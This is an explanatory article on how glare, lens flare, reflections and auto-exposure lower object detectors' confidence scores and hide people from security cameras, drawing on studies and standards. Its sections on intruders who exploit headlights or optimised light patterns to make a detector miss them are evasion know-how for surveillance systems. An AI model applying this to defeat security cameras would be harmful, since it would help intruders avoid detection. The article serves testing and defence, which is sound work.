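# How Glare and Lighting Changes Make Object Detectors Fail, and What This Means for Security Cameras

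## How a camera and a detector turn light into an alarm

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a set of boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Security cameras, driver-assistance systems and robots use detectors to react to things without a human watching. A camera-based detector works only from the light that a lens gathers and a sensor measures, so a change in the light can change the output even when nothing in the scene has moved. A reflection can cover a person, or a lamp can come on and lower the person's confidence score until the system no longer reacts. These failures can be accidental or deliberate.

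Much of the research on these effects concerns cameras in cars. The physics of the lens is the same in a security camera, but the measured results may differ. A security camera faces the same background for years, often at night, and usually nobody looks at its pictures until an alarm goes off.

### From the lamp to the image

Take a person who crosses a yard at night under a single wall lamp. The lamp might put ten lux on the ground beneath it and far less on the fence opposite. (Lux is the unit of light falling on a surface; a full moon gives well under one lux, the midday sun up to about 100,000.)

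The light that reaches the camera then depends on the surfaces that reflect it. A wool coat reflects diffusely, scattering light in all directions, so it looks about equally bright from anywhere in the yard. Wet paving, a car window or a polished door handle produces specular reflection, which is mirror-like and concentrated in one direction. A camera in that direction records a small, very bright highlight, while a camera two metres to the side may record almost nothing. Most materials reflect light in both ways. A rain-soaked jacket has its own diffuse colour with specular streaks on top that shift with every step.

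The lens focuses this light on the sensor, but some of it scatters or reflects inside the lens and lands on the wrong part of the sensor. This stray light is called lens flare. Coatings reduce it, but no lens is immune, according to *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a study of emergency lights and car cameras. Flare is one cause of glare, the general word for direct or reflected light strong enough to hide detail in the image.

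Each pixel of the sensor adds up the light that reaches it while the shutter is open. A pixel that reaches its maximum is saturated and can't record any further increase in brightness, so a saturated area comes out uniformly white. Very dark areas produce so little signal that it is hard to distinguish from the sensor's own noise. Auto-exposure, which automatically sets the shutter time, gain and sometimes aperture, is meant to keep the picture between these limits. It usually adjusts for the frame as a whole, so if a van's headlights sweep the yard, the camera may darken the entire picture, including a person the headlights never lit.

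The camera then processes the image by suppressing noise, adjusting contrast and colour, and compressing the result. This can make a dim picture look better, but it cannot recover differences that the sensor did not record.

### Boxes, scores and box merging

Detectors in the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family are a convenient example because they are common and their makers document them in detail. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest generation from the company Ultralytics and names surveillance among its uses.

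The program first resizes the frame, typically to 640 pixels on its longer side. This shrinks a pedestrian 60 pixels tall in a frame 1,920 pixels wide to 20 pixels. For a 640-by-640 image, the detector uses three grids, of 80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells, and proposes one box per cell, which gives the total of 8,400 boxes stated in Ultralytics' documentation. It then gives each box one score per class. Most such models are trained on COCO, a photo collection with 80 classes of everyday objects. With those classes, the detector produces 672,000 scores per frame, nearly all of them close to zero.

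The score mixes several judgements. In the original YOLO design of 2016 it was a product, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes as

$$P(\text{class}\mid\text{object}) \times P(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU}.$$

IoU, or "intersection over union", is the area shared by the predicted box and the true box, divided by the total area they cover together. In use, nobody knows the true box, so the network has to estimate the fit. The estimates are multiplied, so modest doubts in each can lower the score considerably. For example, 0.9 for "something is here", 0.9 for "it is a person" and 0.8 for the fit give about 0.65. Current versions instead convert one unbounded number per class, the logit, to a value between 0 and 1.

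The detector then discards every box that scores below the detection threshold, which Ultralytics sets to 0.25 by default. Several boxes usually remain for the same walker, since neighbouring cells respond to the same coat. Non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates. As Chakrabarty (2026) explains in *YOLO26*, a review of the same model, the procedure keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it reaches a set limit, and repeats with the boxes that remain. Suppose three boxes score 0.81, 0.74 and 0.33, and the limit is 0.5. The 0.74 box has an IoU of 0.8 with the best box, so it is deleted. The 0.33 box has an IoU of only 0.1 and stays, perhaps because it shows a second person near the gate. When two people walk shoulder to shoulder, their boxes can overlap by more than the limit, and the procedure then deletes a correct box.

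YOLO26 has a second output branch trained to give one box per object, so it needs no merging. Jocher and colleagues presented this branch as the default in June 2026. Ultralytics' current documentation lists merging as the default again, because it raises accuracy on COCO by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Either branch can miss a person in bad light, because both compare a confidence score with a threshold and bad light can push that score too low.

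### From a box to an alarm

A detection in a single frame is rarely enough to trigger an alarm. A tracker links detections in successive frames into one continuing object, and the recorder waits for enough evidence that the object is real. *Filters*, a page in the manual for the open-source camera recorder Frigate, describes one method. The software counts any score below a minimum as zero. It then takes the median of the object's scores so far, adding zeros if there are fewer than three, and accepts the object once the median reaches a second, higher threshold.

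Frigate's example settings use a minimum score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.85. If the walker scores 0.70, 0.55 and 0.85 in the first three frames, the 0.55 counts as zero because it is below the minimum. The median is then 0.70, which is below the threshold, so the system does not yet treat the walker as real. In the manual's example, the median reaches 0.875 in the fourth frame and the system accepts the object. Using the median prevents a single high score from triggering an alarm, though a single low score can delay one. According to the manual, setting the minimum too high discards people who are far away or partly hidden and breaks up their tracks.

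Operators can also filter detections by the size and proportions of the box, for example to remove a tree that the detector labels as a person. But if glare hides a real person's legs, the box gets shorter, and the filter may reject a correct detection.

The system then applies an alarm rule to the remaining tracks. IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), an international standard for testing video analysis, covers rules such as line crossing, intrusion and loitering, and includes night and poor light among its degrees of difficulty. A rule for the yard might be "a person crosses the line between gate and shed after ten in the evening". If the track breaks just before that line and a new one starts just after it, neither track crosses the line, so the rule is not met.

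A human reviewer receives a clip only at this point. A false alarm, which is an alert for something that is not there, takes the reviewer half a minute to check, and enough of them make the reviewer lose some trust in the system. In a missed detection, a person is present but the detector produces no box above the threshold, so no clip enters the reviewer's queue.

### Counting hits and misses

The threshold trades these two errors against each other. Suppose that test images from the yard contain ten people, and that someone runs the detector at three settings:

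| Threshold | Boxes kept | Correct | False | People missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of people the detector found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and developers usually set the threshold where F1 peaks, here 0.25. But F1 weighs false alarms and missed people equally, and a site that sends a guard to every alert may sensibly prefer 0.50.

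Lowering the threshold recovers a missed object only if the detector has produced a usable box for it. For one small YOLO model in *Adaptive Distance Detection and Adaptive Instance Segmentation* (2026), recall reached only 0.64 with the threshold at zero, because the other 36 percent of objects had no matching box.

A confidence score is not automatically a true probability, so the same score can mean different things in different settings. The clearest examples come from far outside security. *BleedOrigin* (2025) tested YOLO models on finding the source of a bleed in endoscope video. Their accuracy was close to zero at the default confidence threshold of 0.25 and became usable only at 0.01, because the correct boxes had scored so low. In *Automated Dislocation Detection in Electron Channelling Contrast Imaging* (2026), a study of crystal defects under the electron microscope, lowering the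 threshold from 0.25 to 0.025 raised counting accuracy from 90.8 to 99.3 percent, while precision stayed at or above 96.8 percent. Neither result can be used to set the threshold for a yard camera, but both make it risky to assume that a factory setting that works by day will also work at night.

Average precision avoids the choice of threshold. It is computed by ranking all boxes of a class by confidence, going down the list, and averaging the precision at each correct box. If there are three people to find and the ranked boxes are right, right, wrong and right, the precision at the three hits is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the average is 0.92. A person the detector never finds contributes zero. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all classes. On COCO, it is also averaged over ten levels of strictness about how closely a box must fit, and the five sizes of YOLO26 score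 between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100.

A change in lighting can make a detector miss people without lowering its mAP. If dusk halved every score, the ranking and the mAP would stay the same, but a system with a threshold of 0.25 would no longer detect a pedestrian whose score fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

### Accident, opportunity and design

Rain on the paving, a neighbour's new floodlight or a van turning in the street can change the light enough to make the yard camera's detector fail. Such a failure is called naturally occurring because nobody arranged the conditions to cause it. After a series of 16 crashes in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, Feldman and colleagues recorded a parked car through a Tesla's front camera. One detector gave the car a confidence of 0.98 with the car's emergency lights off, and 0.03 in a frame with them on. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's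 own detector and do not claim to have shown that it failed in this way.

An attacker can use the same lights deliberately, with equal effect. Feldman and colleagues also consider someone who switches on emergency lighting beside a road to disrupt passing cars, and they bought the lights for their own experiments from an online shop. They compare this attack to Rowhammer, a reliability fault in memory chips that attackers learned to exploit. An intruder in the yard might use ordinary light in the same way, by parking a car with its headlights towards the camera or waiting for the van.

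Light that an algorithm designs goes further. A program tries out patterns, colours or positions of a projected spot, reads off how the detector responds, and moves towards whatever hurts it most. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, give the general form of such a search:

$$\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(F(x),\,F(x+\delta)\big).$$

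Here $x$ is the image, $F$ is the model, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $D$ is the difference between the model's outputs before and after the change. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. With real light, the power of the lamp or the area of the spot would set this limit. The resulting image may not resemble anything that ever occurs in a yard.

A failure is adversarially induced whether an intruder exploits headlights or uses a computed pattern of light. The physical weakness can be the same one that rain exposes by accident, such as a patch of saturated pixels where a person should be, but the tests have to differ. Testing for accidental failures requires footage of ordinary nights and a measured failure rate. That rate is close to useless against someone who picks the moment. If glare blinds the camera for ten minutes a day, a person who crosses at a random time has a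 0.7 percent chance of crossing during the glare, while a person who has watched the yard for a week can do so every time. To test for this kind of exploitation, the tester should look for the worst conditions that a visitor could arrange or wait for. Testing against designed light requires an algorithmic search with a stated budget, followed by a trial with a real lamp and camera.

Opportunism gets the least attention of the three, possibly because it falls between two fields. The US standards institute NIST (2025) excludes failures without an adversary from its classification of attacks on machine learning, and its evasion attacks involve someone who modifies the input. An intruder who waits for the van is an adversary but doesn't modify the input.

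### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

Research on failures that attackers cause deliberately starts from a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and means. Attack success rates from two studies are hard to compare unless their threat models match.

Guo and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which steer the model to one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, which only need to cause an error. Feldman and colleagues instead use "targeted" for an attack aimed at a particular car. In the yard, the attacker's goal is for the detector to miss the person. The survey's measure for this is the disappearance rate, the share of objects that the detector misses completely after the change.

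Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its training data, architecture and parameters. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to test against the worst case. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and read the model's outputs, yet recent black-box methods typically fool image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box attackers fall in between. An intruder can hardly send a thousand test images to someone else's camera, but can buy the same camera and practice on it. Attacks built on one model also often work on another, and if the camera runs a detector whose parameters anyone can download, the intruder can practice under close to white-box conditions.

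Studies of light differ most from the rest of the field in what the attacker can control. Many attacks change pixel values directly, which requires access to the image after the camera has taken it. A physically realizable attack has to work through the lens, at changing distances and angles. NIST adds that detectors are harder to evade than classifiers because the attack must succeed on many boxes of different sizes at once. Someone with a lamp controls its position, power, colour and timing, but not the camera's exposure, the weather or the other lights in the street. The effect also has to last. A person needs perhaps ten seconds to cross the yard, so a detector that analyses five frames a second has about fifty chances to detect them.

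## How glare, lens flare and reflections hide or duplicate objects

A single bright lamp can spoil the yard camera's picture in several ways at once, and software can reverse only some of the damage. The lamp's reflection can cover part of a person with a white patch. Some of its light can scatter inside the lens and wash out the rest of the picture, and the camera may react by darkening everything the lamp doesn't light. The detector may also mistake a person's reflection in a nearby window or wet car for a second person.

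Much of the evidence dates from before 2025, and newer models have since replaced the detectors in those studies. The older results are better evidence of how the failures happen than of how often today's detectors fail.

### Highlights that appear and vanish

The Phong model, a common approximation from computer graphics, splits the light that a surface reflects towards the camera into a diffuse and a specular part:

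$$I = k_d\cos\theta + k_s\cos^n\alpha.$$

Here $I$ is the brightness at the camera, and $\theta$ is the angle between the lamp's direction and the perpendicular to the surface. A perfect mirror would reflect the lamp's light in one direction only, and $\alpha$ is the angle between that direction and the camera. The constants $k_d$ and $k_s$ set the strength of the two parts. A higher exponent $n$ represents a more polished surface, which has a narrower highlight. The diffuse part doesn't depend on where the camera is.

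With an exponent of 50, which suits a fairly glossy surface, the specular part falls to about 83 percent of its peak at 5 degrees from the mirror direction and to 18 percent at 15 degrees. Suppose that a patch of wet car door has a diffuse part of 40 and a specular peak of 400, and that a pixel can record at most 255:

| Angle from mirror direction | Specular part, share of peak | Total light | Recorded value |
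|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 440 | 255 |
| 5° | 83% | 370 | 255 |
| 10° | 47% | 226 | 226 |
| 15° | 18% | 111 | 111 |
| 20° | 4% | 58 | 58 |

Small movements can produce this whole range. When a surface turns, the direction of its mirror reflection turns twice as far, so swinging a car door by 7.5 degrees takes the patch from pure white to 111. If the door stays still, moving a camera six metres away about 1.6 metres sideways has the same effect. Each fold of a wet jacket has its own angle, and all these angles change with every step the wearer takes.

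A highlight hides the colour and texture underneath it, and its sharp border adds an edge that doesn't belong to the object. Highlights are also hard to detect automatically. Esfahani and Wang (2021), in *Robust Glare Detection*, collected 200 photographs of glare from the web and trained a network to mark the affected areas. They point out that glare also occurs indoors and at night, that reflective surfaces can cause it, and that its appearance varies with shutter speed and exposure. Their network relied on glare being bright, nearly colourless and low in contrast. The version with the best F1 score found 76 percent of the glare on average, but only 45 percent of the area it marked was glare. White paint and pale sky can have the same properties, which may explain some of the errors. Newer networks may do better, but a camera that used this one to warn its operator about glare would give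 many false warnings.

### Stray light inside the lens

Lens flare can affect parts of the picture that contain no shiny surface. *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study from Ghent University, gives two causes. Dust and scratches on the lens scatter light, which tends to spread over the picture as a haze, or veil. Every boundary between air and glass also reflects a little light back, and these internal reflections often produce ghosts, compact spots of light that can lie far from the image of the lamp that caused them.

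A veil does its damage by adding light. Take a person in a pale coat with a pixel value of 60, in front of a fence with a value of 20. One common measure of contrast divides the difference between two values by their sum:

$$C=\frac{60-20}{60+20}=0.50.$$

A veil of glare that adds 100 to both the coat and the fence raises the coat from 60 to 160 and the fence from 20 to 120. The difference is still 40, but the contrast drops to 0.14. If the pixels saturate at 140, the camera records the coat as 140 instead of 160, and the contrast drops to 0.08. With another 20 units of glare, the camera records both as 140, and the person can't be distinguished from the fence.

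The same veil does much less harm in a well-lit area. If the coat and fence had values of 600 and 200, and the sensor could record them without saturating, a veil of 100 would lower the contrast only from 0.50 to 0.40. *Veiling glare and Dynamic Range measurement from two images* (Koren, 2022) describes stray light as a fog over details in the darker areas. Those are the areas where an intruder is most likely to walk. The loss can be large even with good equipment. In the laboratory tests of *Camera Dynamic Range Measurement*, glare reduced dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest light that a camera can capture, by 48 percent on average across four types of lens.

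Souksava, Baudin and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement of the flare evaluation for cameras and imaging applications*, express a lens's resistance to flare in decibels:

$$\text{flare attenuation}=10\log_{10}\frac{E_s}{E_f}.$$

$E_s$ is the light from the lamp that falls on the camera, in lux. $E_f$ is the light that would have to fall on a matt white surface for it to look as bright as the flare. A higher figure is better, since each increase of ten decibels means a tenfold reduction in flare.

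Suppose a van's headlights put 100 lux on the yard camera's lens. The flare is as bright as a white surface under 0.1 lux if the lens has 30 decibels of attenuation, or under 1 lux if a worse lens has 20 decibels. The fence and a person in a dark coat stand in 1 lux of lamplight. The fence reflects 30 percent of it and the coat 10 percent, so the contrast between them is 0.50 without flare. It falls to 0.33 with the better lens and 0.08 with the worse one.

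A lamp can cause flare from outside the picture, where someone reviewing the footage can't see it. Souksava and colleagues placed a lamp 48 degrees to the side, outside the camera's field of view. It lit the lens as brightly as the general lighting lit the test chart. A strong patch of flare covered one side of the image and reduced its contrast.

Many security cameras light the scene at night with near-infrared lamps, which people can barely see or can't see at all, and this light can cause more flare than visible light. Souksava and colleagues compared visible light with near-infrared light at a wavelength of 940 nanometres, using one automotive camera and two lenses. The lenses had the same optical design, but only one had a filter that blocks infrared. Near-infrared light caused more flare with both lenses, especially the unfiltered one. Many security cameras move their infrared filter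 aside after dark, which makes them similar to the unfiltered lens. Testing one car camera isn't enough to tell how large the effect is in security cameras generally, but a flare test in visible light may overstate how well a camera performs at night.

### What flare does to detectors

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, measured the effect on six detectors of that period. They listed the ways a car's camera can fail, wrote software to simulate them, and applied 130 variants of these failures to street photographs from the KITTI driving dataset. For flare, the software drew bright spots at random positions and angles. A car counted as found only if the predicted and true boxes had an IoU of at least 0.7.

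Flare reduced the average precision of all four single-camera detectors, from 87 percent to 60 in the least affected and from 89 to 57 in the most affected. Two other detectors, which combine the pictures from a pair of cameras, lost at most 13 points. Ceccarelli and Secci had added flare to only one picture of each pair, and they think the clean picture partly made up for it, a benefit that a yard with only one camera would not get.

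In the same experiments, overlaid images of lens dirt did little harm. Average precision, averaged over 36 dirt patterns, stayed within three points of the clean result. Raindrops did more harm, and the most damaging of five patterns reduced one detector from 88 percent to 21 percent. The dirt result probably understates the risk of a dirty lens, because an overlay only covers pixels, while real dust also scatters light from any lamp that shines on it. A dusty camera dome may therefore work well all day and fail when headlights hit it.

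The 2026 Ghent study also added artificial flare to pictures from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving scenes. The detector's scores for the same scene changed when the flare moved, and even weak flare could affect them. How much the flare changed an object's pixels was a poor predictor of how much the detector's confidence fell. The detector may already have low confidence in an object that is blurred or partly hidden, so flare can reduce it only slightly.

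Flare can also make a detector report objects that aren't there. At night a car often appears as little more than a pair of bright spots, so a detector can mistake flare for a vehicle. In the yard, a ghost image of a floodlight might trigger a vehicle alert, though the Ghent study contains no security footage.

Newer models still have this problem. When the Ghent group corrected confidence scores for flare, average precision for cars rose by about 0.02 with YOLOv12, a detector from 2025. That gain does not measure how much damage flare does, because the correction only re-ranks boxes that the detector has already produced.

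Ma and Aelterman (2024), in *Lens Flare-Aware Detector in Autonomous Driving*, sorted a detector's boxes by how much added flare had changed the pixels inside them. Before any correction for flare, average precision for vehicles was 0.64 where flare was at least moderate and 0.59 where it was severe, but for traffic lights it rose from 0.70 to 0.76. The two levels contained different sets of objects, so neither change isolates the effect of flare. A vehicle completely hidden by flare had no box to sort, so its loss would not show up in these figures.

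### When the camera darkens the wrong thing

Auto-exposure can hide a person even if no stray light reaches the part of the picture where the person appears. *Examining Autoexposure for Challenging Scenes* (Tedla, Yang and Brown, 2023) describes the usual method. The software calculates the average brightness of the frame, compares it with a fixed target, and lengthens or shortens the exposure in proportion. The paper used a target of 0.13 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is saturated, which looks like roughly half brightness once the camera has processed the image for display.

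Suppose that the yard has settled at an average of 0.13 when the van turns in and its headlights fill a tenth of the frame. They are so strong that their pixels stay at 1 even with a much shorter exposure. To bring the average back to the target, the camera has to darken the rest of the yard to

$$\frac{0.13-0.10\times 1}{0.90}\approx 0.033,$$

which is a quarter of its former brightness. A patch half that size would leave the yard at 0.084. If the patch filled 13 percent of the frame, it would use up the whole target by itself. The camera would then keep shortening the exposure until the headlights were no longer saturated, and by that point the person at the fence would be almost black.

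A camera can avoid this by leaving saturated pixels out of the average. The versions that Tedla and colleagues tested ignored 99 percent of the pixels above 0.9. In the yard, such a camera would keep the fence visible, but the headlight patch and anyone standing in it would be white. If a scene's brightness range is wider than the sensor can record, some part of the image has to be too bright or too dark. Where a person can disappear depends on the method, which many manufacturers keep secret.

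To compare methods of setting exposure, Tedla and colleagues photographed nine indoor scenes, some with moving or flashing lamps, at 15 exposure settings for each of 100 moments. They interpolated between these pictures to get 40 settings per moment. When 33 people compared the resulting videos, most preferred a method that gives extra weight to the visually prominent parts of the picture. But nobody ran a detector on the videos, and a detector may miss people in a picture that viewers like. Tedla and colleagues also smoothed the exposure over several moments, because viewers dislike abrupt jumps. In a security camera, similar smoothing would leave the first frames after a lamp comes on badly exposed.

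Ceccarelli and Secci tested six models at ten brightness levels, from completely black to almost white, and found that large changes in either direction sharply reduced detection in all of them. One single-camera detector held up slightly better than the other three. Its developers had trained it on pictures with random changes in brightness and contrast, but Ceccarelli and Secci considered the evidence too weak to attribute the difference to this training.

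### Traffic signs in low sun

A low sun can cause flare, saturation and wrong exposure at the same time. *GLARE* (Gray, Moraes and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset for this situation, with 2,157 images of 41 kinds of traffic sign, taken from 33 dashboard-camera videos recorded around Orlando. In some images the sun is in a clear sky, and in others it is among or behind bright clouds. Other images look similarly washed out because of the camera's settings.

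Gray and colleagues tested seven detectors on part of this collection. They trained each one in three ways: on LISA, an older American collection of traffic signs without strong sun glare, on the rest of the glare images, and on both together. These are the averages for the seven detectors:

| Training images | mAP, IoU of at least 0.5 | mAP, averaged over ten IoU levels |
|---|---|---|
| LISA only | 34.7 | 19.4 |
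| Glare images only | 59.2 | 39.6 |
| Both | 67.9 | 45.3 |

(The paper's text gives 42.3 for the last figure, but the results it lists for the seven detectors average 45.3.)

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 20-point gap between the first two rows is due to glare, because Gray and colleagues had no matching set of images without glare. The detectors trained on LISA also faced unfamiliar cameras, streets and image quality. Those trained on glare images had an additional advantage, because some test images came from the same videos as the training images. Gray and colleagues couldn't avoid this overlap, since about half of the sign types occurred in only one video.

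The results do support the narrower conclusion that a detector trained without images from such conditions can perform very badly in them. The choice of detector also mattered a great deal. After training on LISA alone, the best of the seven detectors scored 31.2 on the stricter measure and the worst scored 10.0. A security camera always sees the same yard, so its owner could collect training images on sunny evenings more easily than a carmaker could collect them for every road.

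### A second person in the window

Even a sharp, well-exposed reflection in a window can mislead the detector. When someone walks past the glass at night, the camera may record a second person who seems to be inside the building. An ordinary detector has a class for "person" but none for "reflection of a person", so it may well draw a box around both. If an alarm rule covers the area behind the glass, the reflection can trigger the alarm. The tracker can't easily tell the reflection from the person, because the reflection moves just as smoothly.

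In *Towards Reflected Object Detection*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors can learn to tell real objects from reflected ones. They collected 21,059 pictures of ten everyday objects, including cups, chairs and oranges, and labelled each object as real or reflected. They then gave five detectors an extra output for this label and trained them on 70 percent of the pictures.

The best of the five, a version of YOLOv10, reached a mAP of 0.697 when it only had to identify the type of object, but 0.542 when it also had to tell whether the object was real or reflected. The other four scored between 0.387 and 0.540 on the combined task. The best detector scored 0.84 for chairs but only 0.48 for carrots, which were often small, crowded together or reflected in dim screens. Detectors also made errors where a reflection blended into a dark background, or where the mirrored surroundings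 looked like the real ones. A dark window facing a yard can create both conditions.

These figures show that telling reflections from real objects was difficult in 2024, even for detectors that Wu and colleagues had modified and trained for the task. The figures don't measure how often a security camera would count a reflection as an intruder, because the collection contains no people or vehicles and all five detectors were specialized. Newer models may have improved, but the benchmark's own results don't cover them.

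Reflections can also cause missed detections. If a person stands close to a glass door, the boxes for the person and the reflection may overlap so much that non-maximum suppression deletes the one with the lower score, which can be the person's. When a camera looks out through a window, the reflection of the lit room behind the camera adds light to the view of the yard. This lowers contrast, as veiling glare in the lens does, but it also adds edges and shapes from the room.

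Operators often respond to false alarms from reflections in a window by setting the software to ignore that window. The software then also misses anyone who walks in front of it, because the person and the reflection occupy the same part of the picture. Software that ignores all reflections can also miss someone when a wall blocks the direct view, because the reflection may be the only sign that they are there.

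### Losses that software cannot undo

Saturation causes a permanent loss because it turns many different values into one. With a veil of 100 and a limit of 140, original values of 40, 60 and 200 all come out as 140, and no calculation can recover the right one. Software can fill the white area with something that fits its surroundings, but any person a detector then finds there is part of the software's guess. In the 2026 Ghent study, a flare-removal network made the opposite error, sometimes erasing real traffic lights or changing their colours.

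A veil without saturation is easier to deal with. If the software knows that the veil has added 100 to every pixel, it can subtract 100 and get back the original 60 and 20. What it can't remove is the noise that arrived with the extra light. Light reaches the sensor as separate photons at random moments, and the random variation in their number grows with the square root of the total. Suppose that the pixel values in the example are photon counts. Without a veil, the difference between coat and fence is

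$$\frac{40}{\sqrt{60+20}}\approx 4.5$$

times the noise. With the veil it is only $40/\sqrt{160+120}\approx 2.4$ times the noise, and subtracting the veil afterwards leaves this ratio as it was.

Underexposure has a similar effect. If the camera cuts the exposure to a quarter because of the van, it collects 15 photons from the coat and 5 from the fence, a difference of about 2.2 times the noise. Brightening the picture later doesn't improve this ratio, because it multiplies both equally. The sensor's electronics add more noise, so the real ratio is lower. Averaging four frames would double the ratio for a parked car, but a walking person moves between frames and becomes blurred.

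Sometimes a detector misses an object even though the information is still in the picture. The 2026 Ghent study describes "totally vanished" objects, for which the detector doesn't propose a single box. A program that only corrects confidence scores can't recover these objects, because there is no box whose score it could correct. Another detector, or the same one after further training, might find a person whose outline is still in the pixels, but no detector can if the pixels are saturated.

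Ceccarelli and Secci point out that a completely white or black picture is easy to recognise, even though the original is very hard to recover. The camera can alert an operator, who can send someone to look. A saturated patch the size of one person is more dangerous, because the rest of the picture looks normal. Only a new measurement can show what is behind the patch, such as one from a later frame, a shorter exposure, a camera at another angle or a different kind of sensor. A sensor with a higher dynamic range can prevent some of these losses by recording a wider span of brightness.

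### What the standards measure

IEEE (2025), an international association of engineers, has published IEEE 2020-2024, a standard for the image quality of car cameras. It defines common test methods so that carmakers and their suppliers can compare results. An article from a camera manufacturer, Electronic Specifier's *What is the IEEE 2020-2024 standard?*, lists seven things it covers: flare, noise, dynamic range, sharpness, flicker, contrast and the accuracy of the camera's geometry. To measure flare, a tester can shine a lamp at the camera in a dark room, using parallel rays to imitate light from far away. The tester can instead point the camera at an illuminated white chart with black spots, where any light recorded in the spots is flare.

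Imatest, a maker of test software, describes two measures of flare from the standard in its *Stray Light Standards and Recommendations*. Flare Intensity compares the flare with the image of a matt white surface, as the decibel measure of Souksava and colleagues does. Normalized Flare compares it with the direct image of the lamp. Suppose a ghost has a brightness of 10, a white surface under the same lamp would have 1,000, and the lamp itself would have 10 million if the sensor could record it. The ghost is then one hundredth as bright as the white surface and one millionth as bright as the lamp. Flare Intensity is more useful for judging whether the ghost could hide a person, while Normalized Flare shows how well the lens and camera suppress unwanted light. Imatest warns that results from different sensors may not be comparable without a reference such as the white surface or the lamp.

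Neither measure counts missed objects, and detection accuracy is not among the seven topics. A good flare result therefore doesn't guarantee good detection, especially since the Ghent study found that changes in pixel values poorly predict the drop in a detector's confidence. Flare results are still useful for choosing between two cameras before anyone has trained a detector for them.

The counterpart for security cameras is IEC 62676-5, a standard for the image quality of video surveillance cameras that IEC published in 2018. *Security & Surveillance*, a page by the test equipment maker Image Engineering, lists veiling flare among the standard's tests and describes it as stray light, from sources in or near the frame, that washes out contrast and detail. Image Engineering notes elsewhere that the standard also covers low light, dynamic range and infrared illumination. In 2024 IEC added a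 supplement, IEC 62676-5-1, for testing image quality at different temperatures and humidities.

Buyers should still ask how a manufacturer measured flare, because the type of light source matters. Wueller (2016) reported in *Image Flare measurement according to ISO 18844* that the draft of a general camera standard covered only flare from a diffuse white surface, mostly within the field of view. Such a test can miss the haze from a single strong lamp just outside the picture. DXOMARK, the French testing company where Souksava and colleagues developed their method, says that IEEE 2020 has adopted its flare measure and that a new part of ISO 18844 may do the same. For the yard camera, a more direct check is to park a car at the gate after dark, switch on its headlights, and have someone walk along the fence.

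## Why a small change in light can move the confidence score

A confidence score can fall even when nothing hides the object and the picture around it still looks normal. Tung, Kelleher and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Object Detection of Images from Network Cameras*, ran a YOLO model of that time on pictures from fixed public cameras. One camera showed a black pickup truck that stayed parked all evening. The detector scored the truck 0.80 at eight o'clock and 0.64 at nine. At ten, with only street lighting left, it didn't detect the truck.

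### From logit to score

For each box and class, the last layer of the network produces a logit $z$, which can be any number. The detector squashes it into a score $p$ between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p).$$

The second formula gives the slope, which is how far the score moves when the logit changes slightly. The slope peaks at 0.25 for a score of 0.5 and is only about 0.02 for a score of 0.98. Suppose that dusk lowers every logit by 0.5:

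| Score before | Logit before | Logit after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.57 | 0.28 | −0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | −1.35 | 0.21 |

With a detection threshold of 0.5, the object at 0.57 is no longer detected, while the score of the one at 0.98 hardly changes. With Ultralytics' default of 0.25, the object at 0.57 is still detected, but the one at 0.30 no longer is.

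The slope explains why middling scores look jumpy, but an object's survival depends on its distance from the threshold $t$, measured in logits:

$$\text{margin}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.98 has a margin of 3.89 and a score of 0.57 has a margin of 0.28. Even a high score can have a small margin if the threshold is high. For example, a score of 0.95 has a margin of only 0.75 at a threshold of 0.9.

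If the truck's score had come from a single logit, that logit would have fallen by about 0.8 between eight and nine o'clock. This is an approximation, because YOLO models of that time multiplied several estimates to get the score. The same fall would have lowered a car's score from 0.98 to 0.96, a change nobody would have noticed.

Some detectors, including the older but still common Faster R-CNN, score all the classes and a "background" class together so that the scores add up to 1. The slope for a class's own logit is still $p(1-p)$, but the score also falls when another class's logit rises. Dim light could therefore lower the "person" score for someone in a dark coat by making the coat look more like the fence, which raises the "background" logit, even if the "person" logit stayed the same.

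### How pixel changes add up

The next step back is from the logit to the pixels. For small changes, the change in the logit is approximately a sum over all pixel values:

$$\Delta z\approx\sum_i s_i\,\Delta x_i.$$

Here $\Delta x_i$ is the change in one pixel value, and the sensitivity $s_i$ is the change in the logit when that value rises by one grey level. The full list of sensitivities is the gradient. *VATLD* (Gou, Zou and colleagues, 2020), a paper on traffic-light detectors, explains that following the gradient is an efficient way to make a classifier fail with a minimal change to the picture.

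Sensitivities can be positive or negative. Detectors respond in large part to edges, which are differences between neighbouring pixels. Brightening the lighter side of an edge strengthens it and brightening the darker side weakens it, so the effects largely cancel out when both sides change equally.

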